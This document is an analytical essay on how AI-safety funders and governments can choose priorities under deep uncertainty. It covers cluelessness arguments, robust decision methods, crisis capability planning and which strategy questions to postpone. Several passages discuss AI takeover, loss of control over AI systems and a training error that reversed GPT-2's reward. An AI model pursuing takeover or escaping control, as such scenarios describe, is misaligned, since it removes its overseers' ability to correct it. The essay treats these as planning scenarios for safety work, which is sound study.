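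Suppose a safety project raises the chance of human control by one percentage point and lowers the chance of AI takeover by the same amount. If enormous suffering occurs in 2 per cent of futures under human control and 1 per cent of those after a takeover, the project raises the chance of such suffering by 0.01 percentage points. If the two percentages are reversed, it lowers the chance by the same amount. Nobody has measured either percentage, so we don't know whether the project would make such suffering more or less likely.

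One possible route to such suffering is a mistake that reverses an AI system's goals. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI reported that a coding error had reversed the reward while they were training the language model GPT-2 on human feedback. Raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished. After a similar error, a far more powerful system that understood human values in detail might do much more harm than one that was indifferent to people. Defenders of safety research answer that thinking about such errors in advance makes them less likely. Researchers can test that claim now by measuring how often reversals go unnoticed and which checks catch them, but they can't yet test how much suffering the far future would contain under human or AI control.

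### Cluelessness and unawareness

These disputes are examples of cluelessness, a general problem that the philosopher Hilary Greaves has analysed. Someone is clueless when they have no adequate grounds for judging whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's. Greaves distinguishes simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness.

Simple cluelessness affects almost everything people do. Helping a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive and therefore which children are born. One of those children could become a tyrant, but so could one of the children born if you had not helped. You have no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects to favour either choice, so you can ignore them when deciding whether to help.

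In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action would be systematically better, other reasons to think they would be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Because the reasons on each side are specific, they don't cancel out by default the way the two sets of unborn children do. Paying for mosquito nets, for instance, saves children's lives, but it also affects population growth, economic development and the number of farmed animals, and people can argue about the value of each. Early warnings about AI are another example.

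DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes this condition far more widespread. People have not thought of some outcomes at all, and they picture others too coarsely to value them. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers many different worlds, some much worse than others. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would assign it a higher expected value.
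- If their picture of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no basis for such an expectation.
- For any pair of actions, their picture of the consequences across the whole future is that coarse.

So nobody can justify preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds, which give weight to everyone affected, however distant in space or time. This conclusion doesn't apply to other motives, such as honesty or compassion, or to everyday decisions. People know how sandwiches work and have eaten many safely, so they needn't worry about an unimagined catastrophe when they eat another. A funder who cares only about preventing an engineered pandemic before 2030 is somewhere in between, with a goal much narrower than improving the whole future but little experience of the technology involved.

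The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. In *AMA*, the questioner who had raised attention hazards argued that effective altruists now mostly discuss more precise versions of the ideas they had in 2016, and that their search for new crucial considerations has turned up few large surprises. That is some evidence against the premise, although he allowed that they may have searched badly. Another participant thought the movement was too young to be a fair test, and mentioned the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for a way to live forever and could hardly have foreseen modern war. The questioner found such examples less compelling than they first appear, because research on how long the effects of historical events persist generally finds weaker effects than people might imagine. He agreed that a failure to find past reversals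 doesn't rule out future ones.

The argument has influenced at least one person's choice of work. In the discussion under *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a reader who works on animal welfare said they would have been much more likely to work on AI safety if not for DiGiovanni's essays.

### Why a range leaves actions incomparable

DiGiovanni represents this ignorance with a range of expected values, because he thinks any single number would be arbitrary. He uses a rule philosophers call maximality, under which one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability the evidence leaves open. In our example, funding the misalignment grant has a higher expected value than keeping the money at p = 0.7 but a lower one at p = 0.4, so neither option is better, and they aren't equally good either.

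A small bonus shows the difference between options that are equal and options that are incomparable. If p were exactly 0.5, the grant would be worth zero, and a side benefit of 0.05m would make it the better choice. If p is between 0.4 and 0.7, the grant's value with the same bonus ranges from −0.15m to 0.45m. That range includes zero, so the funder still can't tell whether the grant is the better choice. For the same reason, weak evidence in favour of an action doesn't settle the choice.

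Two actions can have overlapping ranges and still be comparable. If two grants are identical except that one also produces a dataset worth 0.05m, their ranges overlap almost completely, but the grant with the dataset is better at every value of p. Two actions are hard to compare when one is better at some values of p and worse at others, and DiGiovanni thinks this happens with nearly every choice that matters for the far future.

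### Do people need precise best guesses anyway?

The most common reply is that the funder must do something with its $100 million, so it may as well act on its best guess. DiGiovanni agrees that the funder has to choose, but denies that this gives it an impartial reason to prefer one option over another. Similarly, someone forced to say which of two sealed boxes is heavier will pick one, but being forced to pick gives them no information about the weights.

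The philosopher Adam Elga has a stronger argument for precise probabilities. Consider two bets on a claim whose probability you can only place between 0.1 and 0.8. One costs you $10 if the claim is true and pays $15 if it is false. The other pays $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. The expected value of the first runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10, so you may decline each in turn. Yet anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. DiGiovanni answers a related argument by rejecting its assumption that people must make each decision without regard to their earlier ones. Someone who remembers taking the first bet can see that adding the second guarantees a profit. That is a fair answer when there are only two bets, but a funder that makes hundreds of grants over several years may not notice which ones combine in this way.

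Others argue that the unknown effects cancel out, as in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni replies that each newly discovered consideration should change people's expectations about the ones still undiscovered, so the unknown effects no longer cancel out. A commenter on *Cluelessness* thought this was good news, because people who know which way their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions, and that updating in an unclear direction is different from not updating.

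Another commenter proposed a wager. If cluelessness is true, there is no reason to prefer any other action, and if it is false, the original best guess is still the best guess, so people should do what they were going to do anyway. This would work if people cared only about impartial value. But the funder could also spend the money on a local hospital, for reasons that don't depend on far-future effects. The wager does not settle how much weight those reasons should get against a best guess the funder now distrusts.

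In August 2026, the EA Forum held a contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument (*Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026), which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Elliott Thornley won first prize by arguing that even if we accept imprecise probabilities, we can still rule out some actions. In a simplified version of his argument, the funder can support a campaign worth (2p − 1)m, support its opponents, whose work is worth (1 − 2p)m, or hold a debate between them that achieves nothing and wastes 0.05m. If the funder can only say that p is between 0.4 and 0.7, the debate is incomparable with either of the other options. But tossing a coin to choose between the campaign and its opponents has an expected value of zero whatever p is, which is better than losing 0.05m on the debate. The funder can therefore rule out the debate without settling on a value for p.

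Thornley would then have the funder choose an action that is uniquely best on at least one of the probabilities it can't rule out. One of the judges objected in *Results* that this is very weak support for an action, because the same action may look terrible on another of them. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company could be best on one view, and leaving to campaign for a pause could be best on another.

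Magnus Vinding, who writes about how to reduce suffering, shared second place. He rejects the all-or-nothing rule, under which a single probability that favours the other option can turn a clear preference into no preference, and proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his measures divides the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The misalignment grant has a midpoint of 0.1m and a half-width of 0.3m, and keeping the money is worth exactly zero, so the degree of preference for the grant is 0.1m divided by 0.3m, or one third.

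The weakness of this measure is that it depends on where the range ends. If the funder lowers the bottom of its range for p from 0.4 to 0.3, the degree of preference falls to zero, and at 0.2 it becomes minus one fifth. DiGiovanni objects similarly that he sees no reason to think the best case is further from zero than the worst. Vinding's measure is useful when the funder can justify the ends of its range, as it might for a project to screen synthetic DNA orders, but less useful for a campaign whose effects depend on politics.

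Another entry that shared second place, written under the name Impartial Partially, defended "bracketing", the idea that people should base decisions on the consequences they aren't clueless about. On this view, the benefit to a child who sleeps under a mosquito net gives you a reason to pay for it, even if you can't assess the net's effects over a thousand years. DiGiovanni doubts that bracketing will settle many choices, because the donation also seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

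The judges reported that the entries had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence for the original argument, since DiGiovanni was himself one of the three judges.

### Uncertain outcomes and reliable strategies

In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, Vinding questions whether people need to foresee outcomes at all. A chess player can't predict how a game will unfold, because there are too many possible positions, but still knows that losing pieces for no reason is a mistake. Politicians and engineers also manage without detailed forecasts. Vinding accepts that uncertainty about strategy grows as aims become broader, but expects it to remain smaller than uncertainty about outcomes. He adds that in many video games, gathering resources and information remains a good strategy however large the game becomes.

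The arithmetic supports part of this. If an action helps in 900 of 1,000 possible futures and does equal harm in the other 100, its expected value is 0.8 times the benefit it brings when it helps, even if the funder has no idea which future will occur. The result depends on the share of futures in which the action helps, not on how many futures are possible.

Chess players can learn how often a habit wins because the rules are fixed, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and they have records of millions of games. AI strategy has no such record. Vinding considers it robust to build a movement of people who want to reduce suffering, promote concern for suffering, and promote cooperation. But early advocates of AI safety were also building a movement, and people still disagree about whether they helped. Vinding's chess analogy refutes the claim that unpredictable outcomes alone make strategy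 hopeless. To show that a particular strategy is reliable, he would also need evidence of how often it has worked.

### Can learning escape the problem?

A funder that doesn't know whether an action would help or harm could try to find out before acting. Suppose a free study would reveal this for certain about the misalignment grant. The funder would then pay for the grant only if it helps, which gives an expected value of pm, or between 0.4m and 0.7m. At every value of p, this is better than doing nothing, and better than making the grant blindly by between 0.3m and 0.6m. Learning therefore seems to resolve the deadlock even under DiGiovanni's strict rule.

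*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* calls it strange that even a strategy for becoming less clueless should be no better justified than acting at random, and asks what makes impartial altruism so different from other fields in which learning helps. The case for such a strategy is strongest for what DiGiovanni calls low-footprint capacity building, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively, because these activities disturb the world less than campaigns do.

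The post also acknowledges some difficulties with imprecise probabilities. One is that new information can widen a range of probabilities, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and nobody can narrow down the probability of some claim at all. A reliable witness reports that either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. The probability of heads was 50 per cent before the report, but afterwards it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

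DiGiovanni's main answer is that learning always has side effects. Money saved for later can't go to something urgent now, and a research project changes what its readers pay attention to and which plans they try. He argues that these side effects could easily outweigh the intended effects, for example by influencing which values or institutions become permanent. In the example, side effects worth anything from −0.5m to 0.5m would put the study's advantage over doing nothing between −0.1m and 1.2m, a range that again includes zero. If the side effects were limited to between −0.2m and 0.2m, the study would still be the better choice at every p.

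The disagreement is thus partly about how large the side effects are. Three months of private reading by one staff member seems unlikely to have side effects as large as those of a public campaign, and DiGiovanni has not shown that it would. He replies that even small acts set off large chains of events when measured over the whole future. A critic responded that one option can still be better in expectation despite large side effects, and that extra capacity has a special advantage because it lets people act on considerations they haven't thought of yet. DiGiovanni said he would like to see that last argument spelled out further.

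### Better concepts or unavoidable chaos

If the problem is ignorance, better theories might reduce it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued for this in an online exchange with another strategy researcher. Ngo complains that many people say that AI safety advocates sped up AI, or that work on AI governance turned the US administration against safety, but almost nobody tries to work out how to avoid similar mistakes. He attributes part of the problem to poor concepts. Even "extinction" is ambiguous, for example, because it is unclear whether humanity would be extinct if everyone had become a digital copy. He wants researchers to develop concepts as well tested as those of physics, where most of the practical conclusions of Newton's mechanics held up even after relativity.

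Ngo's correspondent thought Ngo was giving unusual cases too much weight. In most traditional accounts of AI catastrophe, everyone literally dies, and people can understand the danger without any new concepts. The correspondent agreed that better concepts help to solve technical problems, but thought sign uncertainty arises mainly because society and politics are chaotic. He suggested that pure strategy research might never remove this uncertainty and that people might need to run many simulations of societies like ours.

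Ngo replied that the motion of the planets also looked arbitrary until Kepler found its laws, and that the easiest way to simulate something is to have a good theory of it. The correspondent answered that some things are inherently chaotic, though both were unsure how much of politics is. Ngo's example supports both of them. Kepler's laws made prediction possible, and astronomers can now predict the planets' positions thousands of years ahead, but the inner planets' orbits are chaotic, so tiny measurement errors make forecasts worthless over a hundred million years.

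Chaos is also less of a problem for predicting averages. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a given day next year, but they know that July will be warmer than January in London. Similarly, a funder would need to know whether campaigns like the one it is considering usually help, but wouldn't need to predict every event that follows. In *AMA*, a participant asked whether a good theory of "movements trying to shape transformative technologies" would end cluelessness about building an AI safety movement. DiGiovanni suspected that it wouldn't, because success over a few years is little evidence of good effects in the far future. He allowed that enough information and good enough models could end it in principle, and that sufficiently advanced AI might supply them.

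There are few past cases on which to base such a theory. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American programme that built one, while Germany never came close. In 1975 biologists worried about the first experiments in genetic engineering met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, and the research went ahead without a known disaster. A funder will expect warnings about AI to backfire if they compare it with the bomb, but to help if they compare it with genetic engineering.

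## Choosing actions that hold up across many futures

A funder that can't say how likely each future is can still work out how each grant would fare in it. Robust Decision Making, a method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in their 2003 study for RAND, is based on this idea. It starts with the actions and searches for futures in which they fail, whereas planners usually predict the future first and then look for the best action in it. The aim is to find a robust action, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is best in none.

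### The method step by step

1. List the options, including any plan already in force, and decide what counts as an acceptable result.
2. Generate many futures by varying everything that nobody can pin down. Analysts usually do this with a computer model, which can run thousands of combinations.
3. Score every option in every future, on several measures if the parties want different things.
4. Find the futures in which an option fails, and look for what they have in common.
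5. Revise the option so that it fails in fewer of them, and score it again.
6. Choose signposts, observable events that will trigger a review or change of plan.

This approach uses probabilities late, if at all. Once the parties know that a plan fails only when two or three conditions coincide, they can debate that combination instead of the whole future. RAND researchers working with a water agency in southern California found that its plan became very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply while climate change cut imported supplies more than expected and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could guard against that combination, for example by saving more water, without agreeing on a climate forecast.

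### A payoff table for the funder

Our funder can try a small version of this by hand, comparing three options across three futures. In the first future, misaligned AI systems arrive fast. In the second, misuse spreads as more people gain the means to cause great harm. In the third, power concentrates in a few hands. The funder could pay for alignment research, biological defence, or general capacity, which here means evaluating AI systems, monitoring their use and training staff who can work on whichever danger appears. The scores are invented, and each assumes one option gets the whole $100 million.

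| Option | Misaligned systems arrive fast | Misuse spreads | Power concentrates | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Biological defence only | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| General capacity | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

An action's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the score of the best available action. If the funder pays only for alignment research and misuse spreads, that choice scores 2 where biological defence would have scored 10, so its regret is 8. Biological defence has the same regret if misaligned systems arrive fast. General capacity never scores more than 4 points below the best option, so a funder that wants to minimise its worst regret picks general capacity.

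Expected value can give a different answer. Let p be the probability that misaligned systems arrive fast, and split the remaining probability equally between the other two futures:

- alignment research: 10p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 8.5p
- biological defence: 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p
- general capacity: 6p + 5.5(1 − p) = 5.5 + 0.5p

Biological defence is the best choice if p is below about 11 per cent, general capacity if p is between about 11 and 50 per cent, and alignment research if p is above 50 per cent. A funder whose evidence puts p anywhere from 20 to 45 per cent can therefore choose general capacity without narrowing that range, as long as it accepts the equal split between the other futures.

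### The judgements inside the table

This method can work without probabilities, but someone still has to choose the futures, the options and the scores, and those choices can determine the result.

Suppose the funder counts the futures in which each option scores at least 5. General capacity passes in all three, and the other two options pass in one each. A colleague then divides the misuse future into attacks by individuals, by terrorist groups and by states, and gives biological defence a 10 in each. Biological defence now passes in three futures out of five, while alignment research still passes in one. Listing more versions of the misuse future has had much the same effect as raising its probability, though nothing about the world has changed.

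Minimising the worst regret avoids this problem, because repeating a future doesn't change the worst case. But the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that scores 18 if misaligned systems arrive fast and 0 otherwise. General capacity would then have a regret of 12 in that future. The crash programme has a regret of 10 if misuse spreads, and alignment research still has a worst regret of 8. The rule would therefore switch the funder from general capacity to alignment research because of a proposal that the funder rejects.

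The choice is less sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the other scores stay the same, general capacity has the lowest worst regret unless its score in either of the first two futures falls to 2 or below.

### Planning for AI crises by capability

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They ask what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis, rather than which crisis is most likely. They cite the United Kingdom as a warning. Pandemic influenza topped its official risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for spread by infected people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

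A government cannot afford every capability that might be useful. Mengesha and colleagues offer two criteria for choosing among them: whether a capability is valuable across many possible futures, and whether it protects against the most severe ones at low cost.

They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyber attacks that use AI. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They want the scenarios to be varied rather than likely. An unplanned collection can be badly skewed. They point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the United States used for national emergency planning were about terrorism.

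Each of their 65 capabilities pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use. For every scenario, a rater asks whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without severe side effects. This differs from regret in the payoff table, because an action can help in every future and still be far from the best in some of them.

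In a pilot, the researchers themselves rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. If this holds up, a government could start work on both before its members agree on how much risk to accept. The order changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions then passed in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use passed in 32 per cent.

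The rules all use the same ratings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the raters overestimated the value of coordination, it would rank too high under most of the rules. The researchers say they consider the specific ranking tentative. They also acknowledge that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios implicitly weights the results, but that adding weights would require the predictions they wanted to avoid.

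In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and a single gap would make it fail. This finding may matter more for our funder because our payoff table assumes that each option is useful by itself. If capabilities work only as a set, a funder that pays for half of them may get much less than half of the benefit.

### Preparing without a forecast

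The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments use forecasts to build scenarios rather than to pick a date to plan around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and a government can prepare for several versions of AGI's arrival in the same way.

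Some investments are useful on any timeline, while other strategies depend on a particular one. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on timelines being long.

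The usual argument for early preparation is that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues object that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to a present one, and badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones or hold back defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread thinly and appear late.

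Their list of robust investments also depends on values. For the US government, they count maintaining the country's competitive advantage as part of acting well across scenarios. A reader who thinks rivalry between states is a main source of danger would rate that aim poorly in some futures.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give similar advice, though they start from a different view of AI. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because forecasters have neither a precise model to calculate from nor the group of similar past cases that Frank Knight required for measurable risk. They therefore advise policymakers to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the main assumptions behind those policies turn out to be wrong.

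This leads them to resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm. A resilience policy takes steps in advance to make shocks less likely to cause harm and to limit the damage when they do. For example, tighter control of dangerous biological materials would hinder an attacker whether or not AI had helped with the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor sort such policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
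- building the knowledge and institutions that good defences need, for example through research on AI risks and technical expertise in government;
- specific measures that would help in any future, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers;
- encouraging competition, open release of AI models and a variety of regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on the first three groups. The policies in the fourth would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That advice is hard to apply to open release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

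They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because safety would then depend on a few points of control. If someone stole or leaked a restricted model, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences. In a later essay, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces, they argue against drastic measures more generally. According to Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, it objects that such measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened yet, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. These objections are about legitimacy, which a table of outcomes leaves out unless someone adds it as a measure.

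Some critics accept the advice without accepting the view of AI behind it. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the advice may be correct precisely because AI is not normal, which makes it dangerous for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up. A robust policy needs this kind of agreement, because it lets the parties act together without first settling how AI will develop.

Whether these methods work for AI is mostly unknown. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and concluded that the suitability of Robust Decision Making and similar techniques for the most advanced AI is "largely untested". They don't consider cost-benefit analysis a safe alternative, because it copes badly with high uncertainty and with harms that nobody can express in money. AI planners have nothing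 comparable to a water agency's models of rainfall and rivers, which can be checked against decades of records. Their scores are therefore opinions, and generating thousands of futures would not make those opinions better founded.

### Signposts

In the payoff table, alignment research has the higher expected value once p is above 50 per cent, so a useful signpost for our funder is an event that would move p across that threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should lead planners to revise their assumptions about long timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

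Different decisions call for different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before the systems are released. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses are observable, but the programmes that deliver it need to be set up earlier because that takes years of legislation and administration.

The same problem affects any signpost that appears too late. If training evaluators takes three years and the warning comes one year before the danger, the funder has to start training them before the warning. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), makes this argument about government oversight. It says there is a real possibility of someone developing transformative AI within ten years, and that the institutions to govern it will also take years to build.

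People disagree about whether a signpost should trigger a response automatically. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that it should. If certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appeared, a public body would immediately tighten access, require independent review or suspend the system. Xavier designed the scheme to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but has not tested it.

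Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about such tripwires. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their meaning once a system crosses them. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to organise regular reassessment, without committing anyone to a particular response. This avoids locking in a bad response, but a government could go on reassessing and never act. As a middle course, a government could settle in advance who must decide and how soon after a signpost is reached, but leave the decision itself open.

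### Dividing effort equally

A funder with poor estimates could also give every option the same amount. The best-known evidence for this rule comes from finance. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared an equal split among assets with 14 models that use past returns to calculate the proportions. In each of seven datasets, it fitted the models to past months and measured how their portfolios did afterwards. No model consistently beat the equal split on return relative to risk.

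The models do badly because they use uncertain estimates as if they were exact, which puts too much money into assets that happened to look good in the sample. To optimise a portfolio of 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 average returns and 325 measures of how the returns vary, separately and together. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated, using figures typical of the US stock market, that the standard optimising model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split across 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50 assets. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

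*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replied that the problem was extrapolating from such short samples. With longer records or simple, plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios did better than equally weighted ones. A rough estimate based on sound reasoning may therefore be more useful than a precise calculation from a few years of data.

AI funders have even less data than investors, which seems to favour equal division. In the earlier ranking example, the calculated split of the $100 million was already nearly equal, and it gains almost nothing over an exactly equal one. If the funder's estimates are right, an equal split loses less than 0.1 per cent of the good the money could have done. If work on misalignment is only a third as tractable as the funder thinks, the equal split falls 12 per cent short of the best possible split and the calculated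 one falls 14 per cent short. If it is three times as tractable, the equal split falls 25 per cent short and the calculated one 22 per cent.

The options in that example were fairly similar, as assets in a market tend to be. When investors expect a company to do well, they bid up its price, which lowers the return for later buyers. Charitable projects have no such price adjustment. Suppose a sum of money would do 100 units of good if spent on the best of ten projects, but only 1 unit if spent on any of the others. Splitting it equally among all ten would do 10.9 units. A funder that put it all into one project, and picked the best one only half the time, would do 50.5 units on average.

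Investors also start with a ready-made list of assets, while a funder draws up its own categories. A funder that divides money equally between misalignment, misuse and concentration of power gives misuse a third, but listing biological and cyber misuse separately would raise that to half. Investors can earn a proportional return on even a few shares, but a tenth of the money a monitoring system needs may buy nothing useful.

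Dividing money equally therefore makes most sense when a rough ranking has removed the poor options, the funder can't rank the rest, and each share is large enough to be useful. If results are proportional to spending, an equal split among the three options in the payoff table scores 6, 6 and about 2.7. Its worst regret is 4, the same as for general capacity, but it scores lower than general capacity if power concentrates.

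### Where robust options can fail

A robust option may be mediocre in every future. If misaligned systems are 80 per cent likely to arrive fast, alignment research has an expected score of 8.3, while general capacity, the robust option, has only 5.9. Choosing general capacity would sacrifice much more if the best specialist projects were exceptional.

How strong this objection is depends on which rule the funder uses. Suppose alignment research scored 100 instead of 10 when misaligned systems arrive fast. General capacity's worst regret would then be 94, while alignment research's would still be 8, so minimising the worst regret would favour alignment research. A funder that compared only each option's lowest score would still choose general capacity, because it never scores below 5. A funder that believes a few projects are far better than the rest should be wary of this second rule, or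 keep part of its money for specialist bets.

General capacity can also be used for harm. Staff who learn to evaluate AI systems for safety may leave to help a company build them faster, and a government could use monitoring against its critics. Suppose the funder adds a future in which a government does this, with scores of 1 for alignment research, 2 for biological defence and −7 for general capacity. General capacity's worst regret then rises to 9, and it is no longer the best choice.

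The revision step is meant for cases like this. Adding independent oversight and limits on data collection might lower general capacity's scores by one point in each of the original futures but raise its score in the new one from −7 to −1. Its worst regret would then be 5, again the lowest in the table. The score of −1 assumes that the safeguards would mostly survive a government determined to remove them, which they might not.

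The harder problem is that no table contains futures that nobody has thought of. Defenders of general capacity answer that its value depends less on the details of the future. Trained staff can move to a new problem, whereas a stock of influenza vaccine is useless against a different virus. But the claim that flexible resources help in unimagined futures is a guess about those futures, and DiGiovanni's argument about side effects applies to building capacity too. Mengesha and colleagues can find neglected scenarios by working through combinations of features, but only the features they chose, and they accept that a different team would have chosen a different set.

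A funder could partly test the claim by having one team design the options using its own scenarios, and a second team score them in new scenarios the first team hasn't seen. If general capacity still scored highest, that would be some evidence that it would also help in futures neither team had imagined. The evidence would be weaker if both teams had read the same books and worked in the same field.

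## Leaving questions for later and better-equipped researchers

Some of the questions that make a ranking fragile don't need an answer yet. Our funder has to judge this year whether AI helps people make pathogens, but it doesn't yet need to know how people and superintelligent machines should share the solar system. A question is postponable if people can leave it for better tools or more researchers, including AI systems, to answer in time.

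Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the memo *Which questions can't we punt?* with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar and posted it on 23 February 2026. They propose that strategy researchers choose questions by when people will need the answers, even if this means postponing some that matter more in the end.

### The case for waiting

Strategy researchers already have more open questions than they can work on. At some point, AI systems and growing human attention will enormously increase the capacity for this work. Much of the research people could add today would then be worth tens or hundreds of times less, unless it helps before that point or brings the extra capacity sooner.

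The ranking formula divides by R, the total effort on a question. If nobody needs an answer until 2035, R should include all the work that people and AI systems will do before then. Suppose researchers have spent ten person-years on a question, and AI systems will add the equivalent of 990 more by then. An extra year of work today is worth about a hundredth of what it would be worth without that help, so a question that looks badly neglected now can still be a poor use of money.

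Later researchers should also understand the challenges better, because they will be closer to the events. This assumes that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations come before big ones. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* points out that the world may be very different by the time people face the biggest challenges. Detailed advice written today might therefore rely on institutions that no longer work the same way. If AI instead became superintelligent in a single leap, there would be no period in which more limited systems could help people prepare.

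Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar focus on the "early period", which ends once the world's capacity for strategy research has reached 100 times its present level and had a month or two to produce results. At that level, researchers and AI systems would do as much in a month as today's field does in more than eight years. The three authors guess that the period will last about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Counting from February 2026, it would end in early 2031, or anywhere from the second half of 2027 to 2041. If AI systems learn strategy research later than other skills, people may have to handle a great deal of upheaval before good AI advice is available.

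### What to study now and what to postpone

The memo sorts the questions worth studying now into five clusters:

- **Understanding the early period.** Will a few companies control the most capable models, or will most of the activity move to products built on top of them?
- **Preparing for early challenges.** Could misaligned AI do serious harm before superintelligence? Which checks and balances will stop working once AI plays a large part in society?
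- **Looking ahead.** Which conditions at the end of the early period would make later success more likely, and which early actions will be hard to reverse?
- **Finding ways to influence the early period.** Which uses of AI should people speed up or slow down, so that the most helpful ones come first?
- **Clarifying foundations.** What kind of thing is an AI system, and how should people think about a system made up of both humans and AI?

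Vaintrob and her colleagues include the foundational questions, though they seem out of place in a list of urgent work, because clearer concepts would help with the other clusters and because AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones. They are more sceptical of working backwards from the very distant future, since that requires reasoning across several eras that would each be very different from the present.

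In most areas, they would postpone some questions and keep others:

| Area | Can wait | Worth studying now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI | Rules for managing weaker AI systems |
| Alignment | How governments could align superintelligent AI | How to make early systems safe enough to trust with important work |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very advanced AI makes possible | Nearer-term coups, and coalitions to resist later ones |
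| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | A limited amount of work on what might happen earlier |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI systems capable of making deals will arrive early |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different kinds of AI self-reports | When AI systems might deserve moral concern, and which early decisions would be hard to undo |

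For later-stage issues, they assume by default that a question can wait, and take it up only if they find a specific reason to work on it now, beyond the area being important and neglected. They would often still make a quick first attempt at a postponed question, partly in case they have misjudged what can wait.

Suppose two teams of lawyers apply to our funder. One wants to draft a constitution for a society that includes superintelligent AI, and the other wants to work out who is liable when today's AI agents break the law. Under this rule the funder would support the liability project, even if it thought a good constitution would eventually matter far more.

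### Part filter, part attitude

Vaintrob and her colleagues contrast their approach with three other attitudes. People who favour "implementation not strategy" think they basically know what to do and only need to settle the details. Those who put "big things first" think about the whole future and follow arguments about what will eventually matter most. Those who put "curiosity first" think people are so clueless that they should mostly follow their intellectual interests rather than any system of priorities.

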